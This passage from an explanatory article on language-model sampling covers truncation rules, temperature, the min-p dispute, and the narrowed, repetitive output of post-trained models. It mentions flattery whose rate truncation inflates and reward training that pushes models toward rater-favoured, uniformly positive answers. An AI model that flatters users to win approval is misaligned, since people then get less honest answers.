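| 0.08 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules differ most when one token has nearly all the probability or when many tokens share it evenly. If one token has 95%, top-k of 40 still keeps 39 others, even if they are unsuitable, and as Holtzman and colleagues point out, rescaling makes those tokens more likely than before. Top-p of 0.9 and min-p of 0.2 would keep only the most likely token. At the start of a story, 100 reasonable tokens might have 1% each. Top-k of 40 then discards 60 of them and top-p of 0.9 discards ten, while min-p of 0.2 keeps them all because its cut-off drops to 0.2%.

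Setting top-p to 1, min-p to 0, or top-k to the size of the vocabulary switches that rule off. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still lists top-k, top-p and temperature as the commonly used ways of adding randomness.

### Temperature before or after truncation

When someone sets both a temperature and a truncation rule, the result can depend on which the software applies first. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order, because temperature doesn't change their ranking. Top-p and min-p may keep more tokens if the software applies a temperature above 1 first, because that flattens the probabilities.

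A temperature of 2 turns the six probabilities into 0.32, 0.20, 0.18, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.08. If top-p of 0.9 comes afterwards, it keeps five tokens instead of four. Min-p of 0.2 now has a cut-off of 0.064 and keeps all six instead of three. In the opposite order, the discarded tokens stay at zero whatever the temperature. For min-p the effect has a simple form. When temperature comes first, a token survives if

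$$\frac{p_i}{p_{\max}} \ge m^{T}$$

where $p_i$ is the token's original probability, $p_{\max}$ is the highest one, $m$ is the min-p setting and $T$ is the temperature. A setting of 0.2 at temperature 2 keeps the tokens that a setting of 0.04 would keep at temperature 1.

The order of temperature and truncation matters far more with a long tail of unlikely tokens. In the earlier example, with ten sensible tokens in a vocabulary of 100,000, a temperature of 1.5 raised the share of the unsuitable ones from 1% to 50%. If top-p of 0.95 is applied after that, it has to keep about 90,000 unsuitable tokens to reach 95% of the probability, and nearly half of all draws still land on one. Min-p of 0.1 removes them all, because each is still about 10,000 times less likely than a sensible token. In theory, this gives min-p a clear advantage at high temperatures. But min-p loses that advantage if truncation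 comes first, because top-p of 0.95 then also keeps just the ten sensible tokens.

A report that gives "temperature 1.5, top-p 0.95" without the order in which they are applied could describe two very different samplers. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) proposed another rule, *Min-k Sampling*, to make truncation independent of temperature.

### The 2019 case for truncation

Holtzman and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-2 Large, a base model from OpenAI with 762 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They gave it the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. One method was beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and returns the most probable.

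They measured the perplexity of each set of texts, which is the model's average surprise per token, given as a number of equally likely options. They also counted how many texts ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times. Another measure, HUSE, combines human judgement with the model's probabilities. For each method, twenty people rated how typical each of 200 texts seemed. A classifier then labelled texts as human or machine using only those ratings and the probability the model gave each text. A high HUSE score means that the classifier often confused the two.

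| Method | Perplexity | Texts ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9, no truncation | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
| Top-k of 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k of 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k of 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
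| Top-p of 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Greedy decoding got stuck in a loop nearly three times out of four. Unmodified sampling almost never did, but the model assigned its texts much lower probability than human writing. One continuation of a news story about stranded whales included the word "umidauda", apparently the name of an invented bird species. Holtzman and colleagues attributed such problems to the tail of the distribution, which contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each unlikely but together are sampled too often.

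Top-p came closest to human text on perplexity and had the best HUSE score, but top-k of 640 was nearly as good on both and exactly matched the human rate of loops. The poor results for top-k came from the smaller values that people used at the time. The table also shows selected settings from a wider search, so the experiment is good evidence for cutting off GPT-2's unlikely tokens but much weaker evidence that top-p beats a well-chosen top-k. Unmodified sampling was closest to human writing on one measure, how often texts used common and rare words.

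When Holtzman and colleagues first computed HUSE scores for top-k and top-p, both scored close to 0, even though people liked the texts. Human writers regularly use tokens that these rules discard, and a truncated sampler gives any text that contains one a probability of zero, so the classifier could easily pick out the human texts. The researchers got the scores in the table, including the 0.97 for top-p, by mixing 10% of the original distribution back in, which softens the truncation. The scores near 0 were a fair result for anyone who wants the full range of human text, because the truncated samplers couldn't have written most of it.

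### What a probability threshold guarantees

For some years people used truncation because it worked, without a precise explanation of why. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) gave one in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. Their proof applies to any rule that discards tokens below some probability threshold, including top-k and top-p, whose thresholds change from step to step.

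Suppose a model may underestimate some tokens, but never gives any token less than 95% of its true probability. The true probabilities of the tokens that can occur in real text sum to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least 0.95 in total. That leaves at most 0.05 for tokens that can never occur. Discarding every token whose model probability is 0.05 or less therefore removes all the impossible ones.

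In general, if the model's log-probabilities fall short of the true ones by at most $\delta$, the model gives each token at least $e^{-\delta}$ times its true probability. The same subtraction then gives

$$\hat{p}_i \le 1 - e^{-\delta}\,(1 - p^*_i)$$

For an impossible token the right-hand side is $1 - e^{-\delta}$, and any threshold at least that high is safe. This holds whichever tokens the model overestimates, because the probabilities must sum to 1, so the model can overestimate one token only by underestimating others.

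A threshold of 1% is guaranteed to be safe only if the model never gives a token less than 99% of its true probability, and real models probably miss by much more than that. If a model sometimes gives a token half its true probability, the guarantee requires a threshold of 50%. The proof covers the worst case, in which all the missing probability goes to a single bad token. When errors are spread thinly over thousands of tokens, a much lower threshold removes most of the errors, which may be why truncation works as well as it does.

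Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold must also discard some tokens that people do write. If a model gives a bad token a higher probability than a good one, no threshold can remove the first and keep the second. They developed an experimental alternative based on a known source of error. A model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers, so it can't express every possible set of probabilities. Their method works out which errors this limit could cause, so it can reject some fairly likely tokens and keep some unlikely ones. In pilot tests, it outperformed ordinary thresholds at settings close to greedy decoding.

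The "true" probabilities in the proof are those of human language, and Finlayson and colleagues use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. The proof therefore addresses how to keep a model's output within the bounds of human writing, and it doesn't guarantee that the output will represent the model.

### Locally typical sampling

Top-k, top-p and min-p always keep the likeliest token. Meister and colleagues questioned whether they should, given their finding that words in human text tend to carry about as much information as the model expects at that point. Their rule, locally typical sampling, works as follows:

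1. Compute the entropy of the next-token distribution.
2. Compute how far each token's own information is from the entropy.
3. Keep tokens in order of closeness until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, then rescale.

The six-token example has an entropy of 2.00 bits. The tokens with probabilities 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15 carry 1.00, 2.32 and 2.74 bits respectively, so the second is closest to the entropy, followed by the third and then the first. With a total of 0.3, the rule keeps the second and third tokens and discards the first, which the model would have chosen half the time. With a total of 0.95, it keeps the same five tokens as top-p.

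One practical objection is that the rule favours unusual words when there are many ways to continue. At the start of a paragraph, a model might give "The" a probability of 20% and 80 other openings 1% each. The entropy is then 5.8 bits. "The" carries 2.3 bits and each of the other openings carries 6.6, which is closer to the entropy, so the rule discards "The" at any total up to 0.8, even though a new paragraph doesn't need an unusual first word.

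Meister and colleagues' results show little gain in quality from locally typical sampling. They trained GPT-2 Large further on stories and asked people to rate its output. Locally typical sampling scored 4.15 with a total probability of 0.2 and 4.13 with 0.95. Top-p of 0.95 and unmodified sampling at temperature 1 both scored 4.13, and stories written by people scored 4.12. Each score had a standard error of 0.02, so the differences are too small to show that any method is better. Locally typical sampling produced less repetition than top-k, but about as much as top-p of 0.95.

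The same experiment included MAUVE, an automatic score for how close a set of machine texts is to a set of human texts. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (Pillutla, Liu and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory. The score accounts for two kinds of error: text that the model produces but people would not, and text that people produce but the model does not. In the recommended method, software converts each text into a list of numbers representing its content and style, sorts all the texts into clusters, and finds the share of the human texts ($P$) and the share of the machine texts ($Q$) that fall in each cluster.

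It then compares both sets of shares with mixtures of the two, $R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda)Q$, for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure that is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. Each mixture gives one point on a curve:

$$\left(e^{-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,R_\lambda)},\; e^{-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,R_\lambda)}\right)$$

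The score is the area under the curve. It equals 1 when the shares match perfectly and falls towards 0 as they separate.

Locally typical sampling with a total of 0.2 had the highest human rating in the story experiment and the lowest MAUVE score, 0.78. With a total of 0.95, it had the highest MAUVE score, 0.96, though unmodified sampling and top-p both scored 0.95. People who rate one story at a time can't see that a method keeps producing the same kinds of story, but a score based on the whole collection can reflect this repetition.

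MAUVE is much less useful for detecting the loss of something rare. If there are only two clusters and the machine never produces the one containing 4% of human texts, the formula above still gives a score of about 0.999. MAUVE also compares output with human text rather than with the model's own distribution, so a high score after truncation may simply mean that truncation hid the model's mistakes well.

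### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p improves the quality and diversity of text, especially at higher temperatures. They reported a human evaluation and tests of models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters on science questions (GPQA), school maths problems (GSM8K) and creative writing. The paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, and the organisers chose it for a talk.

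In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined the evidence and concluded that it did not support those claims. Schaeffer (2025) explains in a blog post with the same title that the work began with a doctoral student who had spent three months trying to improve on min-p. The student felt by then that all samplers were roughly the same and that he could make any of them win by choosing which results to present.

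The human evaluation compared samplers at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, each with a "high" and a "low" diversity setting. The paper described two samplers, min-p and top-p, but did not mention a third, plain sampling without truncation, which accounted for a third of the scores in the published data. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p scored higher "across all settings", based on one statistical test that pooled all the conditions.

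Pooling mattered because top-p did badly in the low-diversity condition, where the researchers had set it to 0.1. At that value, top-p keeps only the most likely token whenever that token has a probability of at least 10%, so it is close to greedy decoding. This one weak top-p setting could give min-p an advantage on average.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead tested the high-diversity condition separately for each temperature, rating and rival sampler, in twelve comparisons with 53 participants. Min-p was significantly better in five of them at the usual 5% level. After a correction for running twelve tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. They also read the participants' written comments and found that more people preferred plain sampling than min-p. The data fall well short of supporting the disputed claim that min-p was consistently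 better, though a lack of significant differences among 53 people doesn't prove that the samplers are equal.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran 18 models (nine base models and their post-trained versions) on GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, with six values each for top-k, top-p and min-p. They compared the best score each sampler reached after trying the same number of settings. According to Schaeffer, the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of the models, and top-p did better for the other three.

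This is a fair test of whether min-p outperforms other samplers when each is tuned. It is weaker evidence about high temperatures, where min-p has its theoretical advantage, because each sampler's best score could come from any temperature in the range. Maths problems with one right answer are also a poor measure of variety in writing.

A language model judged the creative writing, comparing each sampler with plain sampling at temperature 1, so a win rate of 50% would mean no difference. For min-p, the paper reported the higher of two results, 52.01% rather than 50.14%. For top-p, it reported the lower of two, 50.07% rather than 50.43%. These gaps are so small that the choice of which result to report accounts for most of min-p's apparent lead. Min-p was also tested at about twice as many settings as top-p, and about ten times as many as plain sampling.

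Nguyen and colleagues replied mainly by changing the paper and collecting more data, according to their critics, whose account this paragraph follows. They confirmed the omitted scores and added them to a table. They withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, which they had based on a search for the term "min-p". They also pointed out that the critics had used the wrong prompt format for some models on GSM8K. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p came out ahead for two post-trained Gemma models.

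They also ran a second human evaluation, with complete stories, a new rating scheme, more reasonable settings for top-p, and temperature applied before truncation instead of after it. The change of order should have favoured min-p, since top-p keeps more unlikely tokens when temperature is applied first. Min-p beat the others in some high-temperature conditions. But it scored lower on quality and diversity in those conditions than it did at more moderate settings, so a user who wanted the best stories would have had no reason to use those high temperatures. The abstract in the conference proceedings still reports "a clear preference" for min-p in human evaluations.

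Schaeffer and colleagues accept that min-p may help somewhat at high temperatures. They also suspect that all samplers perform about equally after equal tuning, but say this needs more research. On the evidence so far, min-p is a reasonable option for someone who has to use a high temperature, but it has no demonstrated advantage at ordinary temperatures.

### What truncation hides from a measurement

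The arguments above are about which sampler produces better text, but truncation also affects measurements of how often a model does something. Suppose the six tokens in the example are the possible first words of a reply, and only the one with probability 0.04 begins a refusal. At temperature 1 without truncation, the model refuses in 4% of draws. With any of the three rules at the settings in the table, it never refuses. A reader who saw no refusals in a thousand truncated draws would naturally take that as strong evidence that the model doesn't refuse this request, even though a thousand unmodified draws would contain about 40.

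Behaviours that are still possible after truncation become more common, because the probabilities of the remaining tokens are scaled up to total 100%. If the most likely first word leads to flattery, the rate of flattery rises from 50% to 54% under top-p of 0.9, 59% under min-p of 0.2 and 71% under top-k of 2.

Even a behaviour that is not rare can vanish if it has many possible wordings. Suppose a model complies with a request in 80% of draws, always starting with the same word, and objects in the other 20%, starting with one of 40 other words, each with a probability of 0.5%. Min-p set to 0.05 removes every word below 4% (0.05 × 80%), so all 40 go and the rate of objections falls to zero. Top-p of 0.9 keeps half of the 40 and lowers the rate to 11%. Top-k of 40 barely changes it. As with a low temperature, the size of the distortion depends on how the model divides its probability among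 wordings.

Mild settings can also remove behaviours that occur partway through a text. If an insult has a probability of 0.02% at each of 200 positions, about 4% of texts will contain one. A top-p of 0.99 removes the insult at every position where more likely tokens cover 99% of the probability. A behaviour disappears completely only if every sequence of tokens that produces it includes a discarded one. If the model can also reach the same insult through tokens that are kept, it will still produce it, though less often.

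Truncation excludes more of the model's possible outputs as the text gets longer. If it discards 3% of the probability at each step, the chance that an unmodified 200-token draw uses only permitted tokens is $0.97^{200}$, or about 0.2%. The truncated sampler then can't produce nearly everything the model would write at temperature 1. Most of this text may differ from permitted text by only a few unusual words, in which case many rates will hardly change. But finding out which rates have changed requires an unmodified sample. Post-trained models probably lose less at each step because they have lower branching factors.

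Neither drawing more samples nor reweighting them can recover texts that truncation has ruled out, because those texts have no chance of appearing. A temperature setting leaves every text some chance, so a researcher who knows the token probabilities can in principle correct for it by giving more weight to draws that it made too rare.

A study of a product that uses truncation should still truncate, using the company's temperature, truncation rule and order of operations. If the company later turns truncation off, or someone else runs the model without it, the 4% of refusals will come back even though the model hasn't changed.

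Long texts from a base model are a harder case. A model learns to continue human writing, and as Pillutla and colleagues explain, its predictions can be far off once its own text no longer resembles anything a person would write. A researcher who wants to know how a base model ends its stories may find that most unmodified samples become incoherent before the ending. Light truncation, such as top-p of 0.95, produces endings the researcher can count, but they come from an altered distribution rather than the model's own. Reporting how many unmodified stories became incoherent alongside the truncated results lets readers judge how much the model needed truncation.

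## Why post-trained models give similar answers even at temperature one

Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation draws from the model's own distribution. For many post-trained models, the answers still look nearly alike, even when a question has hundreds of reasonable answers. This similarity comes from the probabilities that training produced, so changing the sampler does little to reduce it.

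### Why training narrows the choice

Base training scores the model at each step with a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose 30% of human texts continue some phrase with "tea" and 70% with "coffee". If the model gives "tea" a probability of $a$, its average penalty is $-0.3 \log a - 0.7 \log(1-a)$, which is lowest when $a$ is exactly 0.3. Wong (2026), in *Mitigating Post-Training Effects on Generative Diversity in Language Models*, sets out the general proof. If the true probabilities are $q$ and the model's are $p$, then

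$$\text{average penalty} = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when $p$ matches $q$. Base training therefore favours a model that reproduces the full spread of human continuations.

Training for reward instead pushes a model toward the highest-scoring answer, even when another scores almost as well. In Wong's example, an agent picks one of two coins and earns a point if that coin lands heads. Coin A lands heads 50% of the time and coin B 51%. An agent that picks B with probability $b$ earns $0.50 + 0.01b$ points on average, so it does best by picking B every time. Similarly, a chatbot with two almost equally good jokes earns the most reward by always telling the one that raters like slightly more.

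Developers usually limit this with a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which leads to the formula for $p_{+}$ given earlier. Even then, small differences in rating can have large effects. Suppose a model has ten equally likely answers to a question, and raters score one of them 0.3 points higher than the rest. With $\beta = 0.1$, that answer becomes $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as each of the others, so its probability rises from 10% to 69%.

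No temperature setting could have had this effect on the original model, because temperature doesn't change how tokens rank by probability, and equally likely tokens stay equally likely. Post-training adds outside information in the form of ratings, and can move an answer from tenth place to first. Reversing that would require knowing which answers became more likely because of the ratings, and by how much.

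Part of the effect may still resemble a lower temperature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) that raters tend to prefer familiar text. If the reward includes $\alpha$ times a reply's log-probability under the original model, the formula raises the original probability to the power $1 + \alpha/\beta$. When $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5 applied to whole texts. The ordinary temperature setting can't apply or undo this change.

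### text-davinci-002

In 2022 a researcher who writes as Janus described the problem in a blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse*. The post compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

One test prompted both models for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the post-trained model strongly favoured 97. With other wordings, the post-trained model's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%. Its ranking of the numbers by probability seemed unrelated to davinci's, which a drop in temperature alone would not explain.

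People are bad at making up random numbers, so a model that imitates them should favour some numbers too. To get around this, Janus wrote prompts in which someone reports the roll of a fair die. The post-trained model still favoured the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a session with the programming language Python, the post-trained model's numbers were more evenly spread than davinci's. The training had not removed the model's ability to spread its probability across answers, but the model didn't do so in the usual question-and-answer format.

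The other well-known test used the question "Are bugs real?". At temperature 1, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to this question, often giving each successive token a probability above 99%. People have since disputed how common that reply was. Raising the temperature to 1.4 changed little. At 1.9 the replies soon became incoherent, but they followed the same template until the first nonsensical token.

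For example, suppose the template's next word has a probability of 98.99%, one sensible alternative has 1%, and 50,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01%.

| Temperature | Template's next word | Sensible alternative | All unsuitable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.99% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 1.9 | 41.4% | 3.7% | 54.9% |

Going from 1.4 to 1.9 hardly helps the sensible alternative, because nearly all the probability that the template loses goes to nonsense.

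Janus also edited the reply partway through and let the model continue at temperature 0. After most edits, the continuation fit the new words but still concluded that it is up to the individual to decide whether bugs are real. In one case, the final sentence matched the original word for word. Another edit led to a reply that bugs are probably real. Janus had found nothing comparable in the base model, even at low temperatures.

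One person chose these few examples to publish, and Janus noted that some prompts gave varied replies. Prompts that looked like instructions or questions were the most likely to get repetitive ones. Davinci is also an imperfect comparison because, according to OpenAI's later documentation, text-davinci-002 was built on a different base model, code-davinci-002. That could account for part of the difference in which numbers the models gave most often.

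Janus originally attributed the repetition to reinforcement learning from human feedback, including in the post's title. Janus later added a correction saying that, according to several credible sources, OpenAI didn't train text-davinci-002 that way. OpenAI had written only that it used the same human feedback data with a "similar but slightly different training method". The observations are still valid, but they can't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition, and they suggest that other kinds of post-training can cause it too.

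### Book reviews before and after post-training

In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared models' output with the human writing the models had probably learned from. They took 742 books from the review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews each, and asked models for up to ten reviews of each book. A classifier then labelled each review positive or negative.

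The study included the base model Llama-2 and two post-trained versions of it. Vicuna was trained to imitate example replies (supervised fine-tuning), while Llama-2-chat also went through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wu and colleagues reported how many books had an average score above 0.95. Because each book had ten reviews with a yes-or-no label, all ten had to be positive to reach that average.

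| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews | Rough share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8% | 70% |
| Llama-2 (base) | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama-2-chat | 82.1% | 98% |

The last column shows the share of positive reviews that would produce each result if all books were equally well liked. On that estimate, the share of positive reviews rises from about 75% to 98% as the published figure rises from 5.9% to 82.1%. Negative reviews still fall a lot, from one in four to one in fifty, but the published percentages make the human reviews look much more critical than they probably were.

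The base model's reviews were close to the human reviews, and those from both post-trained versions were far from them. This is good evidence that post-training caused most of the narrowing in this model family. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is worse than supervised fine-tuning, because different teams made the two versions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only positive reviews for every book.

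Asking Llama-2-chat to write as a particular person lowered its figure from 82.1% to 58.1% at a temperature of 1.2. Raising the temperature further mostly made the text less coherent. Without truncation, 99.8% of its reviews passed a coherence check at temperature 1, but only 51.2% did at 1.5. Before measuring variety, Wu and colleagues removed the reviews that failed, so their results at high temperatures cover only the reviews that passed.

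### The same ideas from different models

Newer chatbots repeat themselves on a much wider range of questions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for testing. They drew 50 replies to each from more than 70 models, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. Their main results cover 25 of the models.

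Software scored every pair of replies to the same request for similarity in meaning, with identical replies scoring 1. The average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases and above 0.9 in 43.8%, where a case is one model answering one request.

Replies paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is only a guide to the scale. Random pairs usually answer different requests, so they would differ whether or not the models were inventive. A proper baseline would compare 50 people's answers to the same request, which might also share many words and ideas.

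Some of the repetition that Jiang and colleagues found may come from truncation, because their top-p of 0.9 can discard up to a tenth of the probability at every step. They overstate when they describe these settings as maximally aggressive sampling. They also tried a temperature of 2 with min-p of 0.1, and 61.2% of scores still exceeded 0.8. That test restricts the model more than it seems to. If the software applied the temperature first, min-p removed every token that was less than 1% as likely as the top token at temperature one, and wherever the top token had more than 99% of the probability, it was the only one left.

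Different models also gave similar replies, with the average similarity between two models ranging from 0.71 to 0.82. For "Write a metaphor about time", the replies from all 25 models fell into two main groups, a large one that described time as a river and a smaller one that described it as a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page. Mixing models therefore does little to reduce repetition. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may share training data or have been trained on one another's output, but they couldn't test this because developers keep the details secret.

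Similarity scores can understate variety. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, also counted how many of 15 replies were different in substance. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the count was 4.3 even though the average similarity was high, at 0.87. One change to the model raised the count by a quarter, to 5.4, while the average similarity fell only to 0.85.

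### Stories at different temperatures

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) included stories that people wrote for the same prompts as the models. They took 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction and selected popular human stories of 200 to 300 words. Each pair of authors had posted within 15 minutes of each other, which made copying unlikely. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote two stories for each prompt.

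A judge then read one story as a reference and decided which of two other stories had the more similar narrative. A model's self-similarity is how often the judge chose that model's other story over one from another source. This rate would be about 50% if authorship made no difference. Two people judged 100 of these comparisons and agreed on 86. Software judged 53,240 more, using a method that had matched the human judgements 82% of the time.

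Self-similarity was between 80% and 90% for nearly all the larger models, and 30.8% for people. The low figure for people means that when the reference was a human story, the judge usually found a model's story closer to it than another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel's interpretation is that models write an average sort of story, which resembles many human stories without covering the differences among them.

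Researchers tested the effect of temperature on three versions of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, saved at successive stages of post-training. The first had only supervised fine-tuning. The second was also trained on pairs of better and worse replies, and the third had reinforcement learning as well. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0, self-similarity fell from 99.2% to 76.9% for the first version but hardly changed for the other two. Changing top-p between 0.85 and 1 had no consistent effect on any version.

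This suggests that the later stages of training made temperature less useful for getting varied stories. However, the researchers left out the base model because its stories were incoherent and too long, so the comparison has no baseline. They also used a different automatic judge for this test, which had agreed with people 77% of the time, and they didn't try temperatures above 1.

The percentages also depend on which other writers are in the comparison. In a related test, the figure for people was 6.8% when they were compared with the most advanced models and 50.0% when they were compared with the small OLMo versions, whose stories were unlike any human's. A self-similarity of 76.9% therefore doesn't mean that 77% of the stories were the same.

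In a simpler test, Wong asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to name one Great Lake in the United States, 100 times at each of several temperatures. Even at temperature 1.5, it named Lake Huron once and Lake Ontario never. If it had chosen among the five lakes with equal probability, it would have named each about 20 times.

### Whether the probabilities still mean anything

A language model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 40% probability are right about 40% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Wong reproduces two charts from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 that show calibration on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model was well calibrated, but calibration was worse after post-training. Both results fit the theory, since the base model's training rewards accurate probabilities and training for reward does not.

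Draws at temperature 1 represent a model even if it is poorly calibrated, but poor calibration makes agreement among the draws a less reliable sign that an answer is correct. When a base model gives the same answer in nearly every draw, that is fairly good evidence that the answer is correct, but the same agreement from a post-trained model may be much weaker evidence.

Adjusting the temperature can sometimes correct a model's confidence. Suppose a model assigns 95% probability to one of two options on questions where it is right only 70% of the time. A temperature of about 3.5 would bring the 95% down to 70%. This works for a choice between fixed options, as in Cox's method from 1958, but a chatbot writing at that temperature would produce gibberish.

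Calibration matters for more than right and wrong answers. In Janus's dice prompts, the correct probabilities are known, and text-davinci-002 got them wrong. The probabilities a model writes down can also differ from how often it actually gives each answer, as they did in the airport lists that Huang and colleagues collected, so measuring how often a model gives an answer requires sampling from it.

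A fall in entropy is not always a loss. Wong points out that a model can be uncertain because it doesn't know how to prove a theorem or because it knows several proofs, and its entropy may be the same in both cases. Post-training that lowers entropy could therefore be removing wrong guesses or useful alternatives, and we can't tell which from the fall in entropy alone.

### Survey respondents as the yardstick

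Surveys show how much variety to expect in answers to questions about opinions. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* put 193 questions from the World Values Survey to Phi-3 and sampled 500 answers to each at temperature 0.9. The researchers either told the model which of ten social groups to imitate or used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of Phi-3 that other researchers had trained further on Reddit posts from such groups.

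When told to imitate a particular group, Phi-3 gave the same answer in every valid draw on 6 to 17 questions, depending on the group. With no group specified, it did so on 10 questions. The OpinionGPT versions did so on 0 to 7. OpinionGPT's answers were often more varied than those of real respondents, so further training on suitable text can widen a model's distribution of answers as well as narrow it.

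Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 made the answers more varied and closer to the survey results. The instructed model's average distance from those results fell from 0.235 to 0.213, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). Fewer questions got the same answer every time, but many more replies were invalid because software couldn't match them to any of the options. At the chosen temperature of 0.9, between 5% and 6% of the instructed model's replies were invalid, compared with up to 14% for OpinionGPT and at most 3% for people.

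Raising the temperature brings back minority opinions that are missing from the sample at low settings, but it also produces replies that express no opinion. The gain was also modest in this case, since going from 0.6 to 1 reduced the distance from the survey results by less than a tenth.

Reversing the order of the options had a larger effect. It moved the average answer by about a fifth of the scale, because the model tended to choose options near the end of the list. The researchers therefore used each order for half of the draws. With a single order, five hundred draws could have agreed closely and still reflected the order of the options more than any opinion.

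The right amount of variety on each question would not be enough to make the draws resemble a population, because people's answers to different questions are also related. Groups that score high on one question tend to score high on certain others. When the researchers split the real respondents in half, the pattern of these links in one half had a correlation of 0.999 with the pattern in the other. The correlation with the real pattern was 0.158 for the instructed model and 0.090 for OpinionGPT.

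The study found that Phi-3, a small post-trained model, represented these groups poorly. It didn't test Phi-3 before post-training, so we don't know how well the base model would have done.

### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which changes the request instead of the temperature. The user asks for several answers in one reply, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. The user can keep the whole list or have software pick one joke at random according to the probabilities the model wrote.

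The method avoids the repetition because a list of five identical jokes would be a bad answer. Even if the model produced the same list every time, the list would contain some variety. Zhang and colleagues argue that such lists can approximate the distribution the model learned in base training.

If they are right, the lists reveal something that post-training has hidden. But the lists still don't show the model's usual behaviour, because most users ask for one joke, and a joke that comes fourth on every list might never appear when someone asks for just one. The typed probabilities can't establish whether a list resembles the base model either. A researcher would have to sample from the base model and compare.

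Asking models for something different has had limited success. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed each model all the earlier stories from its group of models and asked for a story as different from them as possible. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories remained much closer to one another than to human stories.

### Changing the language of reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate text before they reply. Xu and Zhang got more varied English replies by making a model reason in another language. They began the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", translated into the chosen language, and the model continued in that language. When the reasoning ended, they inserted an English sentence saying that the answer would be in English.

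The experiments covered 15 languages and four models, with 15 draws per question at a temperature of 0.6. When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, it gave an average of 4.3 different answers per question. The average was 5.4 for other languages, 6.2 for Hebrew, and 6.6 when each language was used once. Another model rated the quality of the answers at 96.8 out of 100 when Qwen3-8B reasoned in English and 95.8 when it reasoned in other languages. Languages whose reasoning produced internal numbers further from those for English tended to give more varied answers.

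Raising the temperature also increased variety, and this effect added to that of mixing languages. Mixed languages at temperature 1 gave about as much variety as English at temperature 2. The English baseline's low variety was partly due to its temperature of 0.6, so the main comparison doesn't show how mixing languages performs against unmodified draws at temperature 1.

Xu and Zhang also used questions from the World Values Survey, scoring answers by entropy on a scale from 0 to 100. For Qwen3-8B, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 changed the score from 40.0 to 39.0, while mixing languages raised it to 59.0. For the larger Qwen3-32B, asking for novel answers scored 53.4 and mixing languages scored 50.4, although they say that mixing languages was consistently best. A model that picked options at random would score close to 100, so a higher score means more variety but doesn't necessarily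 mean a better match to what people believe.

The inserted words make these draws different from the model's usual behaviour. Without them, the models reasoned in English when asked an English question. The results show what a model can say after an opening it would rarely produce on its own, which is useful for finding ideas or testing the range of its answers. They can't replace ordinary draws in an estimate of what English-speaking users will see. Someone who wants to know what users writing in Hebrew will see should draw replies to Hebrew prompts, because those users will also read their answers in Hebrew.

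### When similar answers are the right result

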